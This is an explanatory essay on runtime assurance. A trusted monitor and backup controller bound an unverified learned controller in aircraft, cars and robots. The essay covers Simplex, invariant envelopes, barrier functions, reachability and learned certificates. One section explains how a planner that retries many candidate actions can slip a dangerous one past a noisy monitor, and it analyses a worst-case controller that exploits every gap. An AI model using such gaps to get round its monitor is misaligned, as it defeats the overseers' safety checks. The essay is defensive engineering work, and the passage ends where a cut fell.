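# Runtime assurance: bounding learned controllers inside verified envelopes

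## Learned controllers, predictability and runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a small, trusted program monitors a larger, untrusted one and takes over when the larger one is about to cause harm. The untrusted program may be a neural network that flies an aircraft or steers a robot. When the trusted program takes over, it does something simple, such as braking, levelling the wings or holding position. Engineers have used this arrangement since the 1990s under many names, and interest in it has grown because machine learning now produces controllers that perform well but can't be verified by the usual means. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the emerging standard way to enforce safety in real autonomous machines.

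Learned controllers may be hard to get approved. Evaluators, such as certification authorities, test pilots and safety boards, usually want to know what a machine will do before it does it, and a program produced by optimization gives them little basis for predicting that.

### How a learned controller comes about

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical system and computes the next command to its motors, valves or control surfaces. Thermostats and autopilots are both controllers. A controller repeats this process in a loop, and faster ones do so many times a second. Together, the measurements describe the system's state, such as its position and speed.

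Traditionally, an engineer writes the control law as a formula. To hold a weight on a spring near its resting point, the law might be to push against the displacement and the velocity, in proportion to each. A reviewer can explain that the displacement term returns the weight to its resting point and the velocity term damps the swing.

Reinforcement learning arrives at a controller differently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the standard vocabulary. An agent (here, the controller) observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its way of choosing an action for each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

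$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm tries actions, estimates the return that each leads to, and shifts the policy towards the better ones. In current practice the policy is a neural network, and "shifting" it means adjusting the network's numerical weights.

Designers influence this process mainly through the reward. Someone decides how many points to deduct for a collision and how many to award for a prompt arrival, and the optimization determines the rest. Phan and colleagues trained one network to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless something keeps correcting it. The network is small by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, but there are 1,024 weights between those two layers alone, and none of them corresponds to a line in a requirements document.

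Small choices in training can also matter more than the requirement. In the pendulum experiment, the learner was required to avoid any action from which a simple backup could no longer recover. One training method replaced each such action with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The other trained it on the bad action with a heavy penalty. Phan and colleagues then started the finished controllers from the same 1,000 random positions. Those from the replacement method proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs and those from the penalty method in none, a difference that a reviewer could not have seen from the written requirement alone.

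Developers are now putting large pretrained models into vehicles and drones. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the randomness and opacity of these models undermine the explicit specifications, traceable execution and independently checkable correctness that software engineers normally rely on.

### What "predictable" can mean

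People who ask for a predictable machine may want quite different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Bounded behaviour is sure to stay within stated limits, whatever the machine does inside them. For example, a drone in a locked cage is bounded because it will be somewhere in the cage at noon, even though nobody can say where.

A controller is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output. Only some learned controllers are repeatable. A deterministic policy computes a single action from each state, while a stochastic policy computes a probability distribution and samples the action from it. Phan and colleagues trained both kinds. An engineer can get repeatability fairly easily by choosing a deterministic policy and freezing its weights. Without freezing, a deterministic policy can still change. In the design that Phan and colleagues propose, the network keeps learning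 while the backup is in control, so the same state can produce different actions before and after an override.

Behaviour is foreseeable if an evaluator can describe it in advance, action by action. Repeatability does not make behaviour foreseeable. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, but running it may be the only way to find out what that output is, and the exact input may never recur. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) identified this difficulty in software generally in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, long before neural networks were common in control. We can infer that a bridge that has held ten tonnes will hold nine, but we cannot make this kind of inference about programs, because their outputs can jump between neighbouring inputs. Their failures also come from particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than from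 too much of some identifiable stress.

Runtime assurance bounds a machine's behaviour, but it does not affect whether the learned controller is repeatable. It makes the machine's behaviour predictable only after the takeover from that controller, and only if the designers choose a fixed manoeuvre. The automatic ground-collision system on F-16 fighters, for example, always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots thought well of the system partly because the manoeuvre matched their own training, and they cite research finding that trust in automation depends mainly on dependability and predictability. Nobody can predict when the takeover will come, however, because that depends on where the pilot, or the neural network in the pilot's place, takes the aircraft.

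This design will therefore not satisfy an evaluator who insists on predicting every action, though it might satisfy one who accepts firm limits on the system's behavior.

### Why testing alone does not settle it

A controller would have to run without an accident for a very long time before its track record might replace a theoretical analysis of how it works.

Civil aviation tolerates a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this limit by calculating that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years, and that system is likely to be one of many on each aircraft.

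In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. They treat the software as a black box that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small constant probability p. Failures then arrive at a rate λ = Kp, and the chance of running T hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that a system exactly that bad would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

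$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 342,000 years without a single failure. By the same rule, 1,000 pendulum runs without a failure give 95% confidence only that the controller fails in fewer than about three runs per thousand.

Butler and Finelli's example uses a stricter requirement of one chance in a billion of failure per ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing more units at once shortens this time proportionally, but a test that also guards against passing a system ten times worse than required would still take 342 years with 10,000 units.

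Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian analysis instead of this classical one, so that an observer updates their beliefs as failure-free hours accumulate. If the observer starts with no prior opinion, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running another $t$ hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. To reach a higher probability, the observer needs strong prior beliefs, and it is not obvious where those would come from for a novel controller.

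Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that takes one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, needs only 1.32 years of testing. But a flight control program takes ten or more inputs a second, a rate testers can't change, so testing it at the same speed would save no time. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the test oracle, the program that decides whether each answer was right. This problem is probably worse for a network that steers by camera, because the simulated world has to match the real one in every respect the network depends on, and its builders may not know which those are.

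Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a vote among their outputs. This greatly reduces the chance of failure if the versions fail independently, but some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow.

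Littlewood and Strigini note that any repair to a program may introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from a new period of failure-free operation. Developers routinely retrain learned controllers, and each new version in principle restarts the count of failure-free hours.

### One control cycle

Runtime assurance lets a high-performing primary controller remain unverified because the evaluator assesses the safety filter around it instead. The filter consists of a monitor, which checks whether the current state and the proposed action are safe; a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify; and an override rule, which determines when and how far to replace the primary controller's action.

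Phan and colleagues use the example of a rover among obstacles whose backup controller only brakes, as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. Suppose a is 2 metres per second squared, the rover is moving at 4 metres per second with a rock 5 metres ahead, and the control cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

The sensors report speed and distance. The primary controller proposes full acceleration, also 2 metres per second squared, to increase its reward. The monitor predicts that one cycle later the rover would be 4.59 metres from the rock and moving at 4.2 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 4.41 metres. The backup could still stop in time, so the override rule allows the command. On the next cycle, the primary controller proposes full acceleration again. This time the monitor predicts a distance of 4.16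 metres to the rock and a stopping distance of 4.84 metres, so the override rule discards the command. The backup controller brakes, and the rover stops 18 centimetres short of the rock.

The monitor checked only whether the backup controller could still rescue the rover after it accelerated towards a rock, not whether accelerating was a good idea. The states that break no stated limit form the constraint set, but in some of them breaking a limit is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. Checking only whether the system has hit anything yet would therefore be useless. The filter has to keep the system inside a smaller region, the envelope, from which the backup controller can keep it within the limits indefinitely. Finding that region, and proving that it has been found, is a mathematical subject of its own.

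Some override rules switch entirely to the backup, as the rover's does, while others change the primary controller's command by the least amount that keeps the system safe. Some rules return control as soon as the danger passes. Others wait until a separate condition is met, because a rule that returns control too quickly can switch back and forth between the controllers. The monitor also checks the system only at intervals. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues include that delay in their safety proof for drones, so the switch has to happen early enough to cover whatever can happen between two checks.

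Slagel and colleagues' proof treats the primary controller as a black box, which is the main attraction for anyone who has to approve a learned system. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, verifying safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat the verification when that controller changes. They also caution that runtime assurance is meant to add confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

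An evaluator could test the filter instead of proving that it works. If the primary controller gets into trouble once in 10,000 hours, the filter can fail in one emergency out of 100,000 and the whole system still meets the one-in-a-billion figure. About 300,000 emergencies without a failure would support that filter failure rate at 95% confidence. This is a lot of testing, but far less than the hundreds of millennia of operation needed to test the whole system directly. However, the test emergencies have to resemble the ones that this particular primary controller will cause, and retraining may change the mix. A proof that covers every state in the envelope does not depend on the mix, although it does depend on how well the mathematical model fits the real machine.

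### Where the idea came from

The design is older than the interest in learned controllers. In the early 1990s its inventors, Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, were studying factories where no one dared to change the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve both yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

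The usual safeguard at the time was to run copies of the program on several computers and use the majority output. The copies all had the same bugs, so voting gave no protection against them. It also led to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

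Their answer, the Simplex architecture, dropped the requirement that redundant programs agree. Two controllers could behave differently as long as both met the same basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep a passenger alive. A trusted safety controller stood by while the new software ran, and took over if the new software drove the plant towards a dangerous state. In demonstrations, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while the team invited the audience to rewrite the running control program and add any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that such changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

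Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. The system runs the fast program, checks that the list is in order, and falls back on the slow program if it isn't or if time runs out. The result is always correct, regardless of who wrote the fast program.

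Control commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. But one can check whether the resulting state is still recoverable, so Sha accepts a command unless it might lead to instability. He finds the same thinking in the Boeing 777, which flies on sophisticated new control software but keeps a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

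This reasoning applies whether the component that is hard to verify is a rushed upgrade, a human operator or a neural network. It was therefore easy to extend from factory software to machine learning. In 2026, when Zheng and colleagues set out their plans for assuring foundation models in vehicles and drones, they still put a Simplex architecture in charge at run time.

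## What the proofs guarantee about a safe envelope

A proof about a safety filter shows that a system that starts inside a certain region of states, called an invariant region, will never leave it, whatever commands the primary controller outputs. The proof is about a mathematical model, so it bounds the real machine's behaviour only as far as the model's assumptions hold for that machine.

### Forward and control invariance

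Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the two standard definitions in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. A set of states S is forward invariant under a particular controller if the system, started anywhere in S and run by that controller, never leaves S. A set is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant using only commands that the actuators can deliver.

As Hobbs and colleagues point out, whether a state is safe depends on the controller as well as the state. A car 35 metres from a wall may be safe if its backup controller swerves but bound to crash if the backup only brakes.

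Engineers usually write a limit as a function h(x) that is zero or positive as long as the state x respects the limit. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, h is their separation in metres minus 30. The constraint set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. No controller can make this whole set forward invariant, because it includes states in which the aircraft are 31 metres apart and closing too fast to turn away, so the envelope has to be smaller. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is called the viability kernel. No backup controller can guarantee safety over a larger set than this, and most guarantee it only over a smaller one.

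### When a braking car must be overridden

Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle and moving at v metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at b metres per second squared. As with the rover, the envelope is every state in which the car has enough room to stop, which here means d ≥ v²/(2b). A car moving at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs at least 40 metres.

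Forty metres would be enough for a filter that reacts instantly. Suppose instead that 0.2 seconds can pass before the brakes act, and that the primary controller spends this time accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the most that the engine can deliver. With τ for the delay and a for the acceleration, the car needs room for the delay and then for stopping from a slightly higher speed:

$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b} = 4.04 + 41.62 \approx 45.7 \text{ m}$$

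So the override has to happen 45.7 metres before the obstacle. The calculation uses the car's maximum acceleration and nothing else about the primary controller.

If only 4 metres per second squared of braking is certain, perhaps because the road may be wet, the distance grows to 56.1 metres. On dry roads, the filter then intervenes about 10 metres sooner than it needs to. If the designers assume 5 but the car can brake at only 4, it reaches the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 33 kilometres an hour. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false.

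A computer can check this kind of reasoning line by line. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, did so for the general Simplex design and for a vehicle approaching a wall, using a proof assistant called PVS. Their general rule breaks the safety claim into three smaller ones:

- The system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition satisfied or the backup able to cope.
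- If the primary controller runs for up to one sampling interval after a good reading, no limit breaks, and the system ends in a state that the monitor accepts or the backup can handle.
- From any state that the backup can handle, it keeps the system within the limits for as long as it runs.

The delay affects the middle claim. Slagel and colleagues report that they did not learn how often their monitor had to sample until they were trying to complete the proof.

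### Envelopes found by simulation

A formula describes the car's envelope exactly, but most machines have no such formula. A designer can still often identify a small region that is obviously safe, such as the states in which a vehicle has stopped. The backup-set method expands this region, called the backup set, into a larger envelope. A state belongs to the envelope if the simulated backup manoeuvre from that state breaks no limit and ends in the backup set.

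Write φ_b(θ, x) for the state that the simulation reaches after θ seconds, T for its length, and h_b for a function that is zero or positive inside the backup set. Singletary and colleagues combine the two tests into a single margin:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

The envelope is the set of states with h_I(x) ≥ 0. The inner minimum is the closest the manoeuvre comes to breaking a limit, and the other term tests the manoeuvre's final state.

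To see why the envelope is invariant under the backup, suppose the system starts in a state that passes the test and the backup runs for one second. The remaining T − 1 seconds of the tested path break no limits and end in the backup set, where by assumption the backup can keep the system. One further second therefore also breaks no limits and ends in the backup set, so the state reached after the first second passes the same T-second test. The argument repeats indefinitely, which means a finite simulation guarantees that the system stays within its limits for as long as the backup runs.

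The simulation length T affects how much of the safe envelope the method finds. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If the simulation lasts only three seconds, the test rejects every speed above 15 metres per second, however far away the obstacle is. A longer simulation finds more of the envelope, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as they lengthen. The designer can compensate for a shorter simulation by computing a larger backup set in advance, so that the manoeuvre reaches it sooner.

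Vehicles that can't stop need another kind of backup set. Fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Singletary and colleagues used a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes an aircraft away from a boundary without sending it through an altitude floor or ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues caution that some backup sets have no thickness, so the slightest disturbance pushes the system out, and the backup controller should then bring it back in. They also note that a computer checks the simulated path only at separate points, which does not strictly rule out a breach between them.

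### The largest envelope

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers every possible manoeuvre instead of simulating just one, so it aims to compute the viability kernel itself. It treats control as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the margin h high, and a disturbance such as wind, which is assumed to lower it as much as possible. Each state x gets a value V(x), the smallest margin the system will ever have from that state if both sides play optimally. States with V(x) ≥ 0 are safe, and the controller's optimal moves form an ideal backup.

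In a simplified version with separate time steps, a computer lays a grid over the states, sets V equal to h everywhere, and then repeats the update

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{ h(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

where u is the command, w the disturbance and f(x, u, w) the next state. The value at x is either the present margin or the best margin that the controller can secure from the next step on, whichever is smaller. The computer stops when the values stop changing.

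The grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With M points along each of n dimensions, it has Mⁿ points, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives a running time that grows in proportion. At 100 points per dimension, the two-dimensional braking car needs 10,000 points. The simplified F-16 model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight dimensions and needs 10¹⁶ points, or about 80 petabytes at eight bytes per value. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at around five dimensions. They exceeded it for systems that split into parts with independent dynamics, by solving each part separately and reassembling the exact answer. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, survey other ways of reducing the computation, but still describe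 direct application as intractable in most cases.

### Override rules

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states the general condition for staying inside the envelope: the system must start inside it, the filter must reject every command that fails the monitor's test, and the backup's own command must always pass. Designers who meet this condition still have considerable freedom in how smoothly the filter intervenes.

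Full switching is the oldest rule. With u_p for the primary controller's command, u_b for the backup's and S for the envelope,

$$u = \begin{cases} u_p & \text{if } f(x,u_p)\in S\\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proof has two cases. If the filter allows the primary's command, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked it. If the filter blocks the command, the backup acts instead, and the next state is in S because S is invariant under the backup. The drawback is that the filter can intervene abruptly. According to Hobbs and colleagues, rapid switching near the boundary can wear out actuators and interrupt onboard equipment, and passengers may dislike a car whose only intervention is maximum braking.

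Blending mixes the two commands in proportions that depend on the margin:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_p + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

Here h is the margin of the envelope, h_I in the backup-set method, and β sets how small the margin gets before the backup has much influence. If β is 0.5 per metre, the backup has 0.7% of the command at a margin of 10 metres, 37% at 2 metres and all of it at zero. Singletary and colleagues, who flew this rule on a modified F-16 in 2024, prove that it keeps the envelope invariant, because the system can leave only by crossing the boundary, where the command is entirely the backup's. The proof assumes continuous time. A computer that updates the blend at intervals needs an extra margin, for the same reason as the braking car.

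A control barrier function makes the smallest correction that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. At each instant the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_p\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = γh, the margin can decay at most exponentially, so it approaches zero but never passes it. For machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, this is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites an early use by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, who applied it to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

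The braking car shows the effect. Ignoring the delay, its margin is h = d − v²/(2b), and the constraint works out as an upper limit on acceleration:

$$u \le -b + \frac{b\,\gamma\,h}{v}$$

If γ is 1 per second, and the car is again travelling at 20 metres per second with b at 5, the filter permits the full 2 metres per second squared of acceleration at 68 metres from the obstacle. At 60 metres the car may hold its speed but not increase it, at 50 metres it must brake at 2.5, and at 40 metres it must brake at the full 5. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

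The function h must meet two conditions. In every state of the envelope, some command within the actuators' limits must satisfy the constraint. Otherwise, the filter can reach a state where the quadratic program has no solution. The function must also respond directly to the command. Distance alone doesn't qualify for the car, because acceleration changes the speed at once but the distance only later. Designers who use the quadratic program still have to find a large control invariant set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the key challenge of the method.

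Predictive filters plan several steps ahead. At each step the filter looks for a sequence of N commands whose first member is as close as possible to the primary's proposal:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_p\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k\in C,\ \ x_N\in C_b$$

C is the constraint set and C_b is a backup set. The filter carries out the first command of its plan, then plans again. A valid plan always exists, because the unused part of the previous plan, extended by one step inside the backup set, still meets every condition. The backup-set method relies on a fixed manoeuvre, whereas this filter can compute a new escape route for each situation. However, the computer must solve an optimization problem in every control cycle.

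When a machine has a finite number of states and actions, the filter can be a lookup table of permitted actions, which reinforcement learning researchers call a shield. The learner can choose any action the table permits in its current state. To build the table, a computer deletes every state that breaks a limit, then every state where all available actions might lead to a deleted state, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to delete. Suppose a robot on a grid uses one unit of charge per step and must never be stranded away from its charger. The computer first deletes the states where the robot is away from the charger with no charge left, then those with one unit left and two or more squares to go, and so on. The remaining states have at least as many units of charge as squares to the charger. When the two numbers are equal, the table permits only a step towards the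 charger.

### A backup that nobody has verified

Full switching and blending both require a backup controller analysed in advance, and for complicated machines that can be as hard as analysing the primary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its filter always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked is permanently safe, meaning that the system breaks no limit while carrying out the sequence or while repeating its last command forever afterwards.

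In each cycle, the primary controller proposes a command. The unverified backup then proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one and ends somewhere safe. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence, and the system carries out the primary's command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored sequence.

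The safety proof is a short induction. The stored sequence is permanently safe at the start, and only another permanently safe sequence can replace it, so the system always follows a safe one. The proof allows either controller to be wrong at any time. A second theorem, on interference, shows that the primary keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands and if the backup and the decision module always find a safe continuation where one exists. This theorem is needed because a filter that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the safety theorem.

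Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation on groups of F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup came from neural networks built to keep pairs of aircraft apart. When these networks were used directly with three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the run-time checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft began circling as if on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. An evaluator could have known beforehand that the aircraft would stay at least 1,500 feet apart, but not that they would circle.

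The guarantee then depends on the checker having an accurate model and enough time. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. With two seconds between decisions, that allows at most 110 seconds of lookahead, and only if each aircraft has its own processor. Uncertainty adds computation because the checker must follow every state the system might reach. For seven simple robots, a method based on sets called zonotopes did this in about two milliseconds. The fifteen-aircraft model has 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues thought an existing tool for such calculations was unlikely to scale that far. They instead simulated a single future for each plan.

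### What every guarantee assumes

All these theorems are conditional, and they share most of their conditions.

Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Models are often simplified. Singletary and colleagues, for example, represent a fighter as a point mass that flies exactly where it is pointed, in air with no wind. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance w that can take any value in a set W, and to require that the envelope be invariant for all of them. If W is too small, real disturbances will eventually fall outside it. Enlarging W shrinks the envelope, as happened with the car when its guaranteed braking fell from 5 to 4, and if W is large enough there may be no envelope left.

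The filter also needs accurate information about the system's state. The braking car's filter used exact values of distance and speed, but a real filter has only estimates from sensors. The timing assumed in the proof must hold, including the delay before the actuators respond. The system must start inside the envelope, and the primary controller must reach the actuators only through the filter. Finally, the written limits must be the right ones. A filter that enforces only a minimum altitude gives no protection against other aircraft.

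An evaluator who requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours therefore needs to know how often these conditions fail. That figure has to come from tests and measurements, because the theorem doesn't contain it. The proof does reduce what has to be tested, since measuring a car's braking on wet roads is easier than testing everything a neural network might do with the car.

### Learned envelopes

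Grids become impossible beyond a few dimensions, so researchers now train neural networks to approximate the envelope. The network learns a function like V from simulated or recorded experience, and the filter uses it at run time. This puts a learned component inside the part of the system that evaluators were supposed to be able to trust, and what remains of the guarantee depends on whether anyone verifies the network after training.

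Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present ACoFi, a method that uses no verification. It works from camera images, in a setting where no one can write down the state. A network estimates the safety value of each action that the primary controller proposes. One step later, the filter compares this estimate with a new one that uses the latest image, and records how much the first overestimated safety. The filter requires a larger margin before it lets the primary controller act if large overestimates have been frequent, and a smaller one if they have been rare.

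Huriot and colleagues prove that the share of steps on which an overestimate exceeds the allowance approaches a target the user chooses. In their tests with a simulated car, the target was 20%, and with their settings the average share can differ from it by at most about two percentage points after 1,000 steps. The theorem needs no model of the car, but its guarantee, which they call soft, is much weaker than invariance. One step in five may be an error, and nothing stops the errors from clustering at the worst moment. The filter also measures errors against its own learned values rather than against collisions, and nobody has shown that the learned backup is safe.

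It may still be useful. In a harder simulated driving task of 1,000 steps per run, the primary controller alone spent an average of 287 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi with a 10% target reduced it to 20. The filters also reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi.

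Other researchers train a network and then prove that it is correct. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) require that every state the network accepts respects the limits, and that whenever the network accepts a state, it also accepts the next state under the backup controller. A solver searches the whole range of states for counterexamples, and training resumes with any that it finds. If the solver proves that there are none, the accepted states form an envelope, and the full-switching proof applies.

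Verification limits the size of the networks and systems. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 units, and the systems have between two and six dimensions. The envelope also excludes some safe states, and the share it excludes varies widely between systems. For a pendulum, the verified network accepted 97% of the states from which the backup avoids a violation, compared with 70% for a six-dimensional robot arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart. A filter that uses the cart's network would intervene in many situations where the backup still had ample margin to avoid a violation.

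The guarantee also has a gap, because the solver checks the envelope against a second neural network that imitates the machine's motion under the backup, and the theorem assumes that this imitation is exact. Clement and colleagues suggest that an added safety margin could compensate for errors in the imitation. They also tested a filter for a small racing car in a detailed simulator with sensing errors and a steering delay. The primary controller collided in all five runs, the backup on its own in four, and the filtered system in none. These results are encouraging, but the filter also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the envelope, and the proof does not cover what happens there.

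In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues merge training and verification by passing whole sets of states through the network instead of single points. A training error of zero is itself the proof, and they report that the method scales well with dimension. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes the more common case, in which methods assume complete knowledge of the system and rely on solvers whose running time grows exponentially for deep networks. Learning therefore removes the need for a grid, but proving the result often still takes exponential time.

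### Several candidates and a partly hidden state

In the Simplex proofs, the filter checks one command per cycle, but newer primary controllers often produce many. A language-model planner may try again after a rejection, and other planners generate dozens of actions and submit whichever passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that checking many commands per cycle can invalidate a guarantee when the filter's only information about the state comes from noisy sensors.

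Suppose the monitor's test wrongly accepts a dangerous action with probability α. If the primary controller offers k dangerous actions in turn, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

If each test has an independent error probability of α = 0.05, the chance of at least one error is 40% for ten candidates and 92% for fifty. A primary controller can raise the risk this way just by retrying, even if it isn't hostile. If the errors are not independent, the chance for k candidates can be as low as α or as high as kα, capped at 100%. The original Simplex design is unaffected because it has an exactly known state and a fixed rule, so its test has no chance of error.

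The solution is to certify a set of actions before looking at any proposal, and to control the probability that the set contains any dangerous actions. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on dangerous actions that holds whatever the primary controller does. It is necessary because the worst possible primary controller knows the true state and picks a dangerous action whenever the set contains one, so it acts dangerously exactly as often as the set contains a dangerous action. A weaker test might work with a particular primary controller, but an evaluator would have to check again whenever the developers retrained it.

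Over a whole period of operation, the probability of breaking a limit is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the filter's estimated range of possible states. ε_t is the chance that the filter computes the certified set incorrectly at step t, and η is the chance that the design-time analysis fails. If the filter admits only actions that are safe in every state within the range, and calculates them by a fixed procedure, the ε_t term disappears.

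The bound applies to any primary controller, including one swapped in during operation. It requires that the filter be the only route to the actuators and that it not skip its checks when the primary controller reports high confidence. Γ is easy to underestimate. If a state has 13 components and the filter has an independent 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

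A second theorem sets a limit that no filter can escape. Suppose the same action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and the sensors can barely tell the two apart. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any possible set of readings. Let β be the chance that the filter refuses the action when it is safe, and ᾱ the chance that it certifies a set with a dangerous member in the other situation. Then

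$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

A camera in fog might give nearly the same picture of an empty lane and of a lane with a stationary lorry in it, with δ = 0.1. If the filter allows acceleration on the empty road 95% of the time (β = 0.05), it will also allow acceleration towards the lorry at least 85% of the time. A filter can act only on its readings, so whatever algorithm it uses, its behaviour in the two situations can't differ by more than the readings do.

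A machine can still operate safely in fog, and Wan and colleagues list the options. The designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by keeping other traffic off the road. The filter can restrict the primary to actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. If no such action exists, the filter hands control to the backup. With such filters, poor sensors slow the machine and cause more overrides, but need not make it less safe.

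## How much performance the envelope costs

A safety filter can lower a system's performance by blocking unsafe actions that score well and by blocking safe actions unnecessarily. Suppose a controller can choose an unsafe action worth 10 points, a safe action close to the limit worth 8, or one far inside the limit worth 5. The safety rule forbids the first action, which lowers the best possible score from 10 to 8. If the filter's envelope is so small that it also blocks the second action, the system scores only 5 and loses another 3 points to excess caution.

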